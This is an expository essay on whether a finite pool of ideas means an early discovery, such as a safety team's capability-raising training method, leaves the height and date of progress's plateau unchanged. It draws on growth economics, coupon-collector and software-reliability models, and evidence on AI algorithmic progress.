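# Finite pools of ideas and whether an early AI advance changes when or where progress levels off

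## The question and the terms it needs

Economists and others who study technical progress often picture the improvements available to a field as a stock that each discovery draws down. If the stock is finite, an early discovery may change less than it seems to. The field gets one improvement sooner but has one fewer left to find, so it may end up where it would have anyway. Economists use the idea of a dwindling stock to explain why growth slows. AI safety researchers use it more narrowly, to ask how much harm they do when work meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable.

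Suppose an AI safety team publishes a training method that makes language models follow instructions more reliably. The method also makes the models more useful, so companies adopt it. A commercial laboratory was already working towards the same method and would have had it a year later. (Safety researchers have argued for years over whether their work on training models from human feedback was a case like this.) Has the team changed how good AI will eventually get, when it will get there, or only how good it is during that year?

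The answer depends on the *pool*, the set of improvements in a field that nobody has found yet. Discoveries only shrink a *fixed pool*, but each discovery in a *refilling pool* also adds new improvements to find. The *level* is the total improvement the field has achieved so far, and the *ceiling* is the level it reaches once researchers have found everything in the pool. The *plateau* is the period near the ceiling when the level hardly rises.

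An *early idea* is an improvement that someone finds before others would have found it. Its *level gap* is how much higher the field stands on a given date because of it, and its *time shift* is how much sooner the field reaches a given level. On a graph of level against time, the level gap is the vertical distance between the curves with and without the early idea, and the time shift is the horizontal distance. The same level gap can correspond to very different time shifts. A gap of half a point is a time shift of five years in a field that gains one point a decade, but only about eighteen days in a field that gains ten points a year.

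It is not obvious that a pool of ideas can be finite, because even a few objects can be arranged in a vast number of ways. In *Growth and Ideas*, the economist Charles Jones (2004) calculates that twenty objects, such as steps in assembling a computer chip or ingredients in a chemical formula, can be ordered in about 10^18 ways. Someone who had tried one a second since the universe began would have got through less than a fifth of them. Jones concludes from such calculations that the world will not run out of arrangements to try, but he adds in a footnote a question attributed to the economist George Akerlof, which is how many of them are like chicken ice cream. The question matters here because a pool contains only the good arrangements, and nobody can count those in advance.

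### Height, date and the years between

People who say that an early discovery "makes no difference" may mean that progress in the field levels off at the same height, that it levels off on the same date, or that nothing changes along the way. The reasons for believing each of these claims are very different.

If the pool of ideas is fixed, then by definition an early advance doesn't change the final height. Suppose the field stands at 40 and the pool holds improvements worth 60, so the ceiling is 100. The safety team's method is worth 5. Once the team has published, the field stands at 45, the pool holds 55, and the ceiling is still 100. Data are needed to test the premise that the method brought no otherwise unreachable improvements within reach and that it is worth the same 5 points whatever else researchers find.

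A field with a fixed pool reaches its ceiling when someone finds the last improvement, so an early idea changes the date it gets there only if it changes when that last discovery happens. The date stays the same if the commercial laboratory would have found the method well before the end and everyone searches for the rest of the pool at the pace they would have kept anyway. The second condition is hard to meet, because the laboratory's engineers now have the method and a year to spare. The pool empties sooner if they spend that year on the remaining improvements, or if the better models help people do research. If the method was so obscure that it would have been the last one found, publishing it early also brings the date forward, even if everyone else's pace is unchanged.

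When the date stays the same, progress has to slow at some point to offset the early gain. The field no longer gains those 5 points in the year the laboratory would have found the method, because it already has them. The *clawback* is the share of a present acceleration that the field gives back through slower progress later. Full clawback means that the later date does not move. An argument for full clawback therefore needs a claim about how people search, which a finite pool alone does not provide.

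The early idea does change the years between, because for one year the field is 5 points higher than it would otherwise have been. During that year, companies sell better models and use them to raise money. The public has to cope with these models a year sooner, and safety researchers get an extra year to study such systems. Whether these effects are good or bad on balance is debatable, but an idea must open a level gap on some date to count as early.

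### Fishing, fruit and mining

The idea that inventions might run out is older than the terms now used for it. When Griliches (1989) reviewed the proposed explanations for the worldwide productivity slowdown of the 1970s in *Patents*, the exhaustion of technological opportunities was still a major candidate. One reason was that US patent grants had peaked around 1970 and then fallen for most of the decade.

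"Fishing out" is the economists' name for past discoveries making further ones harder to find. The term owes its place in growth theory largely to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many models of the time implied that a larger research effort should bring faster growth, but the record of the industrialized economies did not support this. Jones proposed a modified model that fitted the record. In models of this family, past discoveries can make later research easier or harder, and fishing out is the case where they make it harder. In his 2004 survey, Jones compares it to fishing in a pond "stocked with only 100 fish", where each catch may make the next one harder. He contrasts this with the "standing on shoulders" effect, in which earlier ideas make today's researchers more productive. Klüppel and Knott (2023) use the term in the same sense in *Are ideas being fished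 out?*, where they ask whether the production of new knowledge falls as the stock of existing knowledge rises.

As a guide to whether a pool is fixed, the fishing picture is worse than it looks. Real fish breed. A lake that anglers have nearly emptied can recover if they leave it alone for some seasons, and a fishery can yield a steady catch for centuries. Jones's hundred fish are a fixed pool only if nobody restocks the pond and the fish have no young. So a person who says that a field is "fished out" has described how hard the next catch is today and has left open whether the stock renews itself. (With ideas, moreover, it would be the catch that did the breeding, and not the fish left in the water.)

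"Low-hanging fruit" has a similar gap. The economist Tyler Cowen used the phrase in the subtitle of *The Great Stagnation* (2011), and it has become the usual shorthand for the view that growth must be harder from now on because people have already made the easy discoveries. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* grants that the easy discoveries went first but disputes the conclusion. The phrase implies that people pick the easiest fruit first, but not how much is left higher up. Fruit also grows back, as fish stocks do, so the phrase doesn't imply a fixed supply.

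In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Holden Karnofsky uses "innovation as mining" to name the hypothesis that ideas in both science and art naturally get harder to find, so that sustaining the same rate of innovation takes more and more effort. The name compares ideas to ore, which is not replenished on any timescale that matters to miners. Karnofsky prefers this hypothesis to two other explanations for why the most admired figures come disproportionately from the past. One is that some lost golden age was better at producing them, and the other is that critics are biased towards the old.

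The mining metaphor also changes how much credit a discoverer deserves. Karnofsky's *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"* contrasts it with the habit of treating ideas as if their authors created them from nothing. One website credits scientists with every life their discoveries ever saved. On the mining view, the scientist made the discovery sooner, and somebody else would have had a chance at something similar later. This is almost exactly the case of an early idea, where the quantity to measure is how much sooner it arrived. Karnofsky even suggests that being very far ahead of one's time should perhaps count as a miss, because if an idea lay unused for decades, others could have found it in the meantime without the world losing anything.

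Karnofsky's hypothesis is only that ideas get harder to find, whereas the word "mining" also implies that the supply is finite. In Karnofsky's *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, new works add to the stock of ideas as well as draw on it. Every admired work narrows what later artists can do without seeming stale, but it also gives them more to work with, as *Romeo and Juliet* arguably did for *West Side Story*. Karnofsky guesses that which effect is stronger depends on the audience.

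### Harder to find does not mean finite

The gap between "harder to find" and "finite" is easiest to see in the equation that growth economists commonly use. In the version that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out, simplified slightly, it reads:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is the level, R is research effort and β (beta) sets how quickly further progress gets harder. (Jones also puts an exponent on R, to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work.) If β is zero, the last factor equals 1 and a constant number of researchers produces the same percentage growth for ever. If β is above zero, the same effort produces a lower growth rate as A rises, so each percentage gain takes more effort than the one before.

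A percentage gain that is harder to achieve can still be larger in absolute terms, because it is a percentage of a higher level. Multiplying both sides of the growth-rate equation by A gives the absolute gain per year, R × A^(1−β). With constant effort, this gain rises with A when β is below 1. When β is exactly 1, the gain is constant and the level climbs in a straight line. When β is above 1, the gain falls as A rises, so even absolute gains get harder. Jones compares this last case to the fishing pond. If the level doubles and effort stays the same, a β of 0.5 lowers the growth rate by about 30 percent but raises the absolute yearly gain by about 40 percent. A β of 3 reduces the growth rate to an eighth of what it was and the absolute gain to a quarter.

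Much confusion comes from mixing up these two senses of "harder". In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured sharp falls in *research productivity*, meaning progress per unit of research effort, for computer chips, crops and medicine. They count progress in percentages, and concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The distinction matters in practice because fields differ. Jones's rough estimate of β for the American economy as a whole is 3, well above the threshold of 1, while the figure for the density of transistors on a chip is about 0.2.

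None of these values of β puts a ceiling on A. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, solve the equation for constant effort. If the level starts at 1 and the growth rate starts at g, then after t years the level is (1 + gβt)^(1/β), which eventually exceeds any given number. The table applies this formula to a field that starts out growing at 5 percent a year. For comparison, the last row shows a fixed pool with the same starting level and growth rate but a ceiling of 2.6, where researchers achieve about 3 percent of the remaining improvement each year.

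| | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 2.7 | 148 | about 5 × 10^21 |
| β = 0.2 | 2.5 | 32 | about 161,000 |
| β = 1 | 2.0 | 6 | 51 |
| β = 3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Fixed pool, ceiling 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The fields in the bottom two rows both reach a level of about 2.5 after a century, and they are never more than about 12 percent apart during that time. Anyone with only a hundred years of noisy data would have trouble telling them apart, although the fixed pool is almost empty and the other field will go on to double its level. That growth is slow. With β at 3, the field needs about 6,700 years to reach a level of 10, so it can look flat to everyone alive even though it has no ceiling.

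Groth and colleagues were answering the economist Alwyn Young's remark that without strong enough help from past ideas an economy "grinds to a halt". It does not halt if research effort stays steady, but it can if research stops. In one version of their model, where population is constant and people care somewhat less about the future than about the present, the best plan eventually takes everyone out of research. The level then stops rising although there are still improvements to find. If instead the number of researchers rises by 3 percent a year and β is 3, the level eventually grows by 1 percent a year for as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

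Proof that AI research is getting much harder would therefore not show that the safety team cannot affect AI's eventual level. The claim that an early idea does not change the final level assumes there is a final level, and a field that follows the standard equation does not have one.

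## What one early discovery does to a fixed pool

The simplest fixed pool holds N ideas that are equally useful and equally hard to find. Each has the same *discovery rate* r, the chance per year that somebody finds it if nobody has yet, and finding one idea doesn't make the others easier or harder to find. The level is the number of ideas found so far, and the ceiling is N.

Software engineers have worked with this model since 1972, when Jelinski and Moranda proposed it for programs whose faults come to light one failure at a time. The faults are the pool and the testers are the researchers. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions. A program starts with N faults, each equally likely to cause a failure, and a tester who removes one does so at once and puts no new ones in. (Without that last condition the pool would refill.) The average number of faults that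 testers have found after t years is then

N × (1 − e^(−rt)),

a curve that rises steeply at first and flattens as it nears N. Can, Khmaladze and Laeven (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations*, describe the model as still in wide use despite its simplicity, although real faults differ in how quickly they show themselves.

### Twenty equal ideas

Suppose the pool holds 20 ideas and r is 0.25, so an idea takes four years to find on average. An idea that is still unfound after three years, or any other length of time, will take another four years on average.

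With all 20 ideas open, the field makes 20 × 0.25 = 5 discoveries a year, and the first one takes 0.2 years on average. That leaves 19 ideas and a rate of 4.75 a year, so the next wait averages 0.21 years. The waits lengthen as the pool empties. With two ideas left the average wait is two years, and with one left it is four. The average time to the last discovery is the sum of all these waits, as a short proof in *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) shows:

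1/(20r) + 1/(19r) + … + 1/(2r) + 1/r

This comes to 14.4 years. Researchers find the first ten ideas in 2.7 years and need six years for the last two.

If the field gets one of the 20 ideas on the first day, 19 are left, so the sum starts at 1/(19r) and comes to 14.2 years. Only the first wait, 1/(Nr), drops out, and it is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Every later milestone, including the tenth idea, the fifteenth and the last, therefore arrives about ten weeks sooner on average.

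Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem. Someone buys packets that each contain one random card and wants a complete set. Pandey (2020) derives a formula for the average number of packets needed in *The mean and variance in coupons required to complete a collection*. By that formula, a set of 20 equally common cards takes about 72 packets on average. If a friend hands over one card at the start, the average falls by exactly one packet, because the first packet would have held a new card anyway. At five packets a year, the full set takes about 14.4 years on average, and the friend's card saves 0.2 years.

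Finding one idea early brings the last discovery forward by only ten weeks on average, even though the field would otherwise have waited four years for that idea. The early idea changes the date of the last discovery only if it would otherwise have been found last, and the chance of that is one in 20. In that case the field avoids a final wait that averages four years, so the average saving is a twentieth of four years, or 0.2 years. The same reasoning applies to the earlier milestones, with different odds.

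| Milestone | Average date without the early idea | Average date with it | Chance that the date moves | Average move when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st idea | 0.2 years | at once | 100% | 0.2 years |
| 10th idea | 2.7 years | 2.5 years | 55% | 0.4 years |
| 15th idea | 5.3 years | 5.1 years | 30% | 0.7 years |
| 19th idea | 10.4 years | 10.2 years | 10% | 2 years |
| 20th idea | 14.4 years | 14.2 years | 5% | 4 years |

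In every row, the chance that the final date moves, multiplied by the size of the move, is 0.2 years. An early discovery therefore brings the final date forward by ten weeks on average, even though it leaves the date unchanged 19 times out of 20. Nobody could detect that average difference by watching one field, because the date of the last discovery has a standard deviation of about five years in this model.

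### The gap closes but the lead remains

Unlike the time shift, the level gap shrinks over time. On the first day, the field is one idea ahead of where it would have been. After t years, the average gap equals the chance that nobody would have found that idea by then anyway, which is e^(−rt). The gap falls to 37 percent of an idea after four years and 8 percent after ten.

*A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2017) finds the same pattern for scientific discovery in general. Its cards are items such as mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets. Under its formula, any head start shrinks by the same fraction at every step when all the items are equally common and the explorer identifies them without error.

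The gap shrinks at the same rate as the field slows down, so the time shift stays at about 0.2 years. At the start, the field gains five ideas a year, so a gap of one idea equals 0.2 years of progress. Ten years later, the gap is 0.08 of an idea, but the field gains only 0.4 ideas a year, so the gap still equals 0.2 years of progress.

The early idea puts the field 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, further along the path it would have followed anyway, and the field stays that far ahead until the pool is empty. Progress does slow after the early idea, from five discoveries a year to 4.75, because there is one fewer idea to find. But the field would have slowed to 4.75 anyway after its first discovery. The last discovery also comes 0.2 years earlier, so none of the original gain is lost, even though the gap in the number of discoveries closes. When ideas are equally hard and effort is constant,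 depletion alone produces no clawback.

An early discovery brings the end much closer in a field that is nearly exhausted than in one that has just opened up. If m ideas are left, one more gives a lead of 1/(mr). That is ten weeks with 20 ideas left, almost ten months with five left, and four years with one left.

### When research effort grows

All these dates assume that research effort stays the same. Similarly, the software model in Littlewood and Sofer's *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* measures the intervals between failures in execution time, the time the program has spent running, rather than calendar time. If a company tests on ten machines instead of one, it finds the faults in a tenth of the calendar time but the same execution time.

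For ideas, the equivalent of execution time is effort. Finding all 20 takes 14.4 years of work at the starting level of effort, and the early idea saves 0.2 years of that work at every milestone. If total effort doubles every year, the time saved halves every year, because the same amount of work takes half as long. The early idea therefore brings a milestone forward by ten weeks at the start, five weeks after one year, under three weeks after two and little more than two days after five.

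A field growing this fast does 14.4 years' worth of work in about three and a half years. By then, the ten-week lead has shrunk to about a week, so roughly nine-tenths of the acceleration has been clawed back. This clawback comes from growing effort, not from the finite pool. The lead would shrink just as fast in a field with unlimited ideas, where the same effort always yielded the same number of discoveries, because any fixed amount of work takes less time when more people do it. An estimate of clawback for AI, such as those by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, therefore depends on how fast effort is growing as well as on how quickly the pool is emptying.

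The lead grows if effort falls. If half the researchers leave when discoveries become rare, the work that the early idea saved would take the remaining half twice as long, so the lead would be 20 weeks.

### What the other researchers do next

In the model so far, nobody changes plans when someone finds an idea. It is as if 20 small teams were each looking for a different idea. When a team's idea is published, that team stops and the other 19 carry on as before, so an early discovery does little for the rest of the search.

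At the opposite extreme, all the researchers work on one idea at a time, and each idea takes them nine months. They finish all 20 after 15 years, which is close to the 14.4 years of the independent search. If they are given one of the ideas at the start, they skip it and reach every milestone nine months sooner. The field's level is one idea higher until the end of the fifteenth year. The nine-month lead doesn't shrink here either, since one idea was worth nine months of progress from the beginning.

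The two fields take almost the same time to exhaust their pools, but one early discovery moves the final date nearly four times as far in the second. Independent searchers make most of their discoveries early, when many ideas remain to be found, so an early discovery saves only 1.4 percent of the total search time. Researchers who work through a list find ideas at a steady pace, so each of the 20 accounts for 5 percent of the total.

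An early discovery can also leave the final date unchanged, even on average. Suppose each remaining idea depends on its own instrument, which engineers will finish on a known date. Finding one idea early by another route does not change when the others are found, so the pool runs out on the same date unless the early idea was due last.

Real researchers fall between these cases. The economist Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that the people best able to rediscover an idea are also likely to hear that someone already has found it. Most of the credit goes to whoever was first, so they have good reason to work on something else. This suggests that real researchers are closer to the list than to the 20 separate teams.

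But news of a discovery may free less effort than expected. Clancy describes work by Lück and colleagues on what happened when the US patent office, which had kept applications secret until it granted the patent, began publishing them after 18 months. Later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 percent. If overlap is a fair sign of reinvention, most inventors who were duplicating someone's work kept doing so even when they could have looked it up.

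Clancy also gathers evidence on r, which is how soon somebody else would have found a given idea. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If people are halfway through a project on average, that suggests about a 2.5 percent risk of being beaten per project. Hill and Stein found a risk of 2.9 percent for structural biologists working on the shapes of proteins. For a year-long project, a risk of 2 to 3 percent means that if the researcher drops the idea, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years.

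Those figures imply a discovery rate about a tenth of the 0.25 in the worked example. Dividing r by ten makes every time span in the model ten times as long. The early idea brings the last discovery forward by two years instead of ten weeks, and after ten years the level gap is still 78 percent of an idea instead of 8 percent. For a typical academic paper, it is usually wrong to say that someone else would soon have found the same idea.

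Clancy cautions that the calculation assumes a constant yearly chance of rediscovery and treats all ideas alike, although independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already expect to be important. A training method that several AI companies are trying to develop is presumably much more likely to be rediscovered in a given year than the idea in an average paper.

### Easy ideas and hard ones

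If some ideas are much easier to find than others, it matters whether an early discovery is an easy one or a hard one. Littlewood and Sofer objected to the software model because they thought a program more plausibly starts out with faults of different sizes. Large faults cause frequent failures, so testers find them quickly and would make their biggest improvements first. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) goes further and assumes a few faults that are easy to find and a great many that are hard, with each fault's failure rate lower than the last by a constant factor.

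Suppose a pool holds ten easy ideas, each with a discovery rate of 1 per year, and ten hard ones, each with a rate of 0.1. An easy idea then takes one year to find on average, and a hard one takes ten. Researchers find the last easy idea after 2.9 years on average and the last hard one after 29.3.

The hard ideas delay the last discovery far more than the easy ones hasten it. Doumas and Spektor (2026) note in *Equal probabilities maximize the expected deficit in the siblings of the coupon collector* that a collector completes the set soonest, on average, when all the cards are equally common. The rates in the mixed pool add up to 11 discoveries a year. If that total were spread evenly over the 20 ideas, the last one would be found after an average of 6.5 years instead of 29.3.

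The field starts out making 11 discoveries a year, so any single idea is initially worth about a month of progress. How that gain changes over time depends on the idea.

| | One easy idea at the start | One hard idea at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Worth on the first day | about a month | about a month |
| Date when researchers have found all the easy ideas | five weeks sooner | no change |
| Lead after five years | under four days | almost a year |
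| Date of the last discovery | about three minutes sooner | one year sooner |

Finding an easy idea early can change the final date only if researchers would otherwise have found it after all the hard ones. The chance of that is about five in a million, and the field would then save a year on average, so the expected saving is about three minutes. A hard idea has about a one in ten chance of being the last one found, in which case finding it early saves the field ten years.

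So a finite pool can produce clawback, provided that its ideas differ in difficulty. The field loses nearly all of its early gain from an easy idea, because others were about to make the same discovery, whereas a one-month lead on a hard idea grows into a one-year lead. Vempaty and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with four items, the most common of which turned up in about half of all draws and the rarest in fewer than one in a hundred. An explorer who already knew the two rarest items learned the rest faster than one who began with the two most common.

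The safety team's training method is an easy idea in this sense, because a company would have developed it a year later. If nobody else had been looking for it, it would be more like a hard idea, and publishing it could bring the last discovery forward by much more than its immediate effect suggests.

Progress may, however, level off before the last discovery. Suppose each easy idea is worth ten points and each hard one is worth one, so the ceiling is 110. (Something like this is true of software, where the faults that cause the most failures are also the first to turn up.) The field then reaches 90 percent of its ceiling after 3.3 years, and most people would say it had plateaued, although the last discovery is still 26 years away.

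One free easy idea brings that 90 percent mark forward by about a month, much more than three minutes. One free hard idea brings it forward by about eight weeks, although it is worth only a tenth as many points, because by then researchers would almost certainly have found the easy idea but would probably still be missing the hard one. Anyone who claims that an early idea doesn't move the plateau therefore has to specify whether the plateau begins at the last discovery or at some level below the ceiling.

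### Search that stops before the pool is empty

People often stop searching before they have found everything. Littlewood and Sofer point out that the last fault in a program may take much longer to appear than the program will stay in use. In such cases the final level is below the ceiling, and an early idea can raise that level permanently.

How much an early discovery raises the final level depends on why people stop searching. If the money runs out on a fixed date, the average gain is the chance that nobody would otherwise have found the idea by then, which is also the level gap on that date. In the pool of 20 equal ideas, a ten-year search finds an average of 18.36 ideas without the early discovery and 18.44 with it. The gain is 0.37 of an idea for a hard idea with a rate of 0.1, and 0.78 for one as unlikely to be rediscovered as a typical academic paper.

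Researchers who work through a list gain more. If they have money for 15 ideas at nine months each and someone gives them one more at the start, they finish with 16.

Other searches end because the next discovery is no longer worth the wait. Suppose there are 20 equal ideas, and researchers give up once the average wait for the next one is more than a year. That happens when three are left, so they stop at 17 with or without an early idea, though the early idea gets them there ten weeks sooner.

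The result is different if some ideas are not worth looking for. Suppose the ten hard ideas take more effort to find than they are worth, so everyone searches for the ten easy ones and then stops. Finding an easy idea early, without searching for it, leaves the final level at ten. Finding a hard one that way, perhaps as a by-product of other work, raises the final level permanently to 11, because nobody would have searched for it.

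### When "same plateau, same date" is true

The claim that an early idea leaves both the height and the date of the plateau unchanged is true in some of these cases, nearly true in others and false in the rest. In the table, the plateau starts at the last discovery, or when people stop searching if that happens first.

| Conditions | Final level | Final date | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
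| The other ideas arrive on dates that the early one cannot affect, and it was not due last | same | same | true |
| Independent search, and the early idea is an easy one among hard ones | same | minutes sooner, after 29 years | nearly true |
| Independent search for 20 equal ideas, effort doubling every year | same | a week sooner, after 3.5 years | nearly true |
| Independent search for 20 equal ideas, constant effort | same | ten weeks sooner, after 14 years | nearly true |
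| Researchers work on one idea at a time and move straight to the next | same | nine months sooner, after 15 years | false about the date |
| Independent search, and the early idea is a hard one | same | a year sooner, after 29 years | false about the date |
| The money runs out on a fixed date | higher on average | same | false about the level |
| Nobody would have thought the early idea worth looking for | higher | same | false about the level |

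## Ideas that replace one another

The fixed-pool model assumes that a field keeps every improvement it finds, so each new idea adds to the earlier ones. Many ideas instead replace earlier ones. For example, a farmer who gets a better variety of sugarcane plants it instead of the old one, which then contributes nothing to the harvest. When ideas replace one another, a field's level is the quality of its best idea so far, called the *record*, and a new idea that falls short of the record adds nothing.

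In a fixed pool, an early idea's level gap closes because others would have found the same idea. Where ideas replace one another, a later, better idea can close the gap even if nobody else would ever have found the early one.

### Searching for a new record

After studying sugarcane breeding, Evenson and Kislev built a model of this kind of search in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976). Each seedling is like a random draw from the distribution of yields that a type of cross can produce, and breeders test many seedlings to find the best. At a station in Barbados, a programme of random crosses released ten important varieties from 1902 to 1912 but only one from 1914 to 1928. By the 1930s it was testing about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. A newer programme, which crossed plants for particular traits, began in 1929 and needed 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five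 successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. In terms of the model, the old programme slowed because its best variety already yielded so much that few random crosses could beat it, not because it had run out of seedlings.

Evenson and Kislev illustrate the model with an exponential distribution. If the mean is 1, about 37 percent of ideas have a quality above 1, 14 percent above 2 and 5 percent above 3. The share keeps falling by the same factor, about 2.7 for each point, but never reaches zero, so there is no ceiling. The best of n draws has an average quality of

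1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which comes to about 7.5 for 1,000 draws.

The sum has this form because any of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one sets a new record with probability 1/n. In an exponential distribution, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. The thousandth draw therefore adds 1/1,000 on average. The first 1,000 draws produce about 7.5 records and the next 1,000 only 0.7. There are always better ideas to find, and the average improvement stays the same, but finding one takes longer and longer.

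### How long an early idea lasts

Suppose the best idea after 1,000 draws has quality 7.5, and someone then finds an idea of quality 9 by another route. Only about one draw in 8,100 is better than 9, so the chance that the early idea is still the best after m further draws is about e^(−m/8,100).

| Further draws | Chance that the early idea is still the best | Average level gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.5 |
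| 1,000 | 88% | 1.1 |
| 8,100 | 37% | 0.2 |
| 40,000 | 0.7% | 0.001 |

If researchers make 1,000 draws a year, the early idea has a 37 percent chance of lasting eight years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 40. If the number of draws doubles every year, they reach 40,000 draws in about five years instead of 40. After that, the field is almost certainly where it would have been without the early idea, even though it has no ceiling.

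The time shift is large up to a level of 9 and zero above it. The field reaches 9 immediately instead of after an average of 8,100 draws. But the first idea better than 10 takes about 22,000 draws on average whether or not the field already has one of quality 9, so its date does not move. Clawback is full for every level above 9, whereas in a fixed pool of equal ideas every later milestone comes a little sooner.

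*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) applies the same reasoning to patents. The chance that a patented technique becomes obsolete in a given year is the number of new ideas for its product that year, multiplied by the share of ideas that are better than the technique. This chance doesn't depend on how long ago the technique was discovered.

All this assumes that people search at the same pace whatever the record is. In Evenson and Kislev's model they stop once another trial costs more than it is likely to gain, and technology then stagnates although better ideas exist. An early idea can trigger that decision and leave the field permanently lower. Suppose a further trial stops being worthwhile once the record passes 8.5. Without the early idea, researchers would have kept going until they found something better than 8.5, and its average quality would have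 been 9.5. With an idea of quality 9 already in hand they stop at once, so the final level is half a point lower on average. (They also save the cost of about 4,900 trials, so they may still be better off.)

In the model, only basic research can prevent this stagnation, because it improves the distribution of potential ideas. If it raises the quality of all potential ideas by the same amount each year, and the number of trials stays constant, the record eventually rises at the same rate as basic knowledge. Extra trials put the record further ahead of basic knowledge but don't make it rise faster in the long run, and the lead from a single early idea gradually disappears.

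### Whether growth can continue

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used this kind of search to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. If each patent is a new record, the 1/n rule explains the constant patenting. Each doubling of total draws yields about 0.7 new records per product, so a steady flow of records needs ever more research.

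For a steady flow of records to produce steady productivity growth in percentage terms, each record must beat the last by the same percentage on average. Kortum showed that this requires the quality of ideas to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of ideas better than x is x^(−β). If β is 3, ideas that are twice as good are always eight times as rare. Searching this distribution leads to the standard growth equation, apart from a constant, and β in that equation then measures how thin the distribution's tail is.

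*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) extends the analysis to other distributions. Whatever the distribution, the share of ideas better than the record after K draws is about 1/K, with some random variation. The distribution determines how much better those ideas are. The table gives the average quality of the best idea for four distributions. Each distribution uses different units, so values are comparable only within a row.

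| Distribution of quality | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws | 1 billion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | 9.99 | 9.99999 | 9.99999999 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Pareto, β = 3 | 13.5 | 135 | 1,354 |

Only the first row has a ceiling. If research effort grows by a fixed percentage a year, each step from one column to the next eventually takes about the same time. The Pareto record then grows at a steady percentage rate. The exponential record grows by steady absolute amounts, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. The normal record also rises for ever, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

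The odds of a new record are the same in all four rows, so determining whether a field has a ceiling requires data on the size of its breakthroughs, not just their number. The early idea's chance of going unbeaten doesn't depend on the ceiling either. If each draw has a 1 in 8,100 chance of beating it, the idea has a 37 percent chance of going unbeaten through 8,100 more draws in any of these fields.

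Jones also shows that steady percentage growth is possible with a thin tail if the number of draws rises fast enough. If a recipe can either include or leave out each ingredient, 10 ingredients give about 1,000 recipes, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion, so each column of the table needs only ten more ingredients than the last. If researchers can evaluate all these recipes and the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the best draw from an exponential distribution also grows exponentially.

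Patent counts give some indication of which tail is realistic. When tails are thin, new records are small improvements, and steady growth needs more of them each year. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, consistent with the constant number Kortum's model predicts, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones calculates that, in Kortum's model, this rise would have increased economic growth eightfold, which did not happen. This favours thin tails, but not decisively. Legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent, and although a separate measure of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

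### Which kind are AI improvements?

Improvements in AI training usually multiply. If one change halves the computing power needed for a given result and another cuts it to a third, together they should cut it to a sixth. Such gains can count as additive because their logarithms add.

The gains from a faster kernel (a low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip) and from better training data are plausibly additive. FlashAttention, for example, makes a central step in language models run faster without changing the number of operations (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). There is no obvious reason for that speedup to matter less when the data improve.

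Whether two improvements are additive can depend on how they are measured. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took seven model recipes and seven public data collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained a small model on each of the 49 combinations. A simple sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores, and some of the rest was noise. Measured in computing power, however, the gains overlapped. Better data alone reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and better recipes alone reduced it 3.7-fold. Without overlap, these gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but the paper's combined figure of 1.57 times a year comes to only about 15-fold over the six years.

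Gundlach and colleagues found overlap among the recipe changes themselves. They estimated the value of several changes by removing them one at a time from a small modern model. Together with the change of architecture, the estimates multiplied to a 21.7-fold saving over an older type of network, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. For four refinements made since 2017, the predicted saving was 3.55-fold and the measured saving was 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold by another method. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. An early idea's level gap can therefore shrink as related improvements arrive, even if the idea stays in use.

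New architectures and optimisers look more like replacements for old ones. A developer normally trains a language model with one main architecture and one optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers. When developers moved from LSTMs, which process text one step at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel, refinements that helped only LSTMs lost their value. The choice of optimiser can also depend on the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues note that the optimiser Adam makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

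Refinements within one optimiser can still add up. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports tests of two changes to the optimiser Muon on a Transformer with 350 million parameters. Separately, the changes lowered the model's prediction error, measured as perplexity, by 0.08 and 0.03, and together by 0.09. On a different architecture, Gated DeltaNet, each change still helped, but the gains no longer added up.

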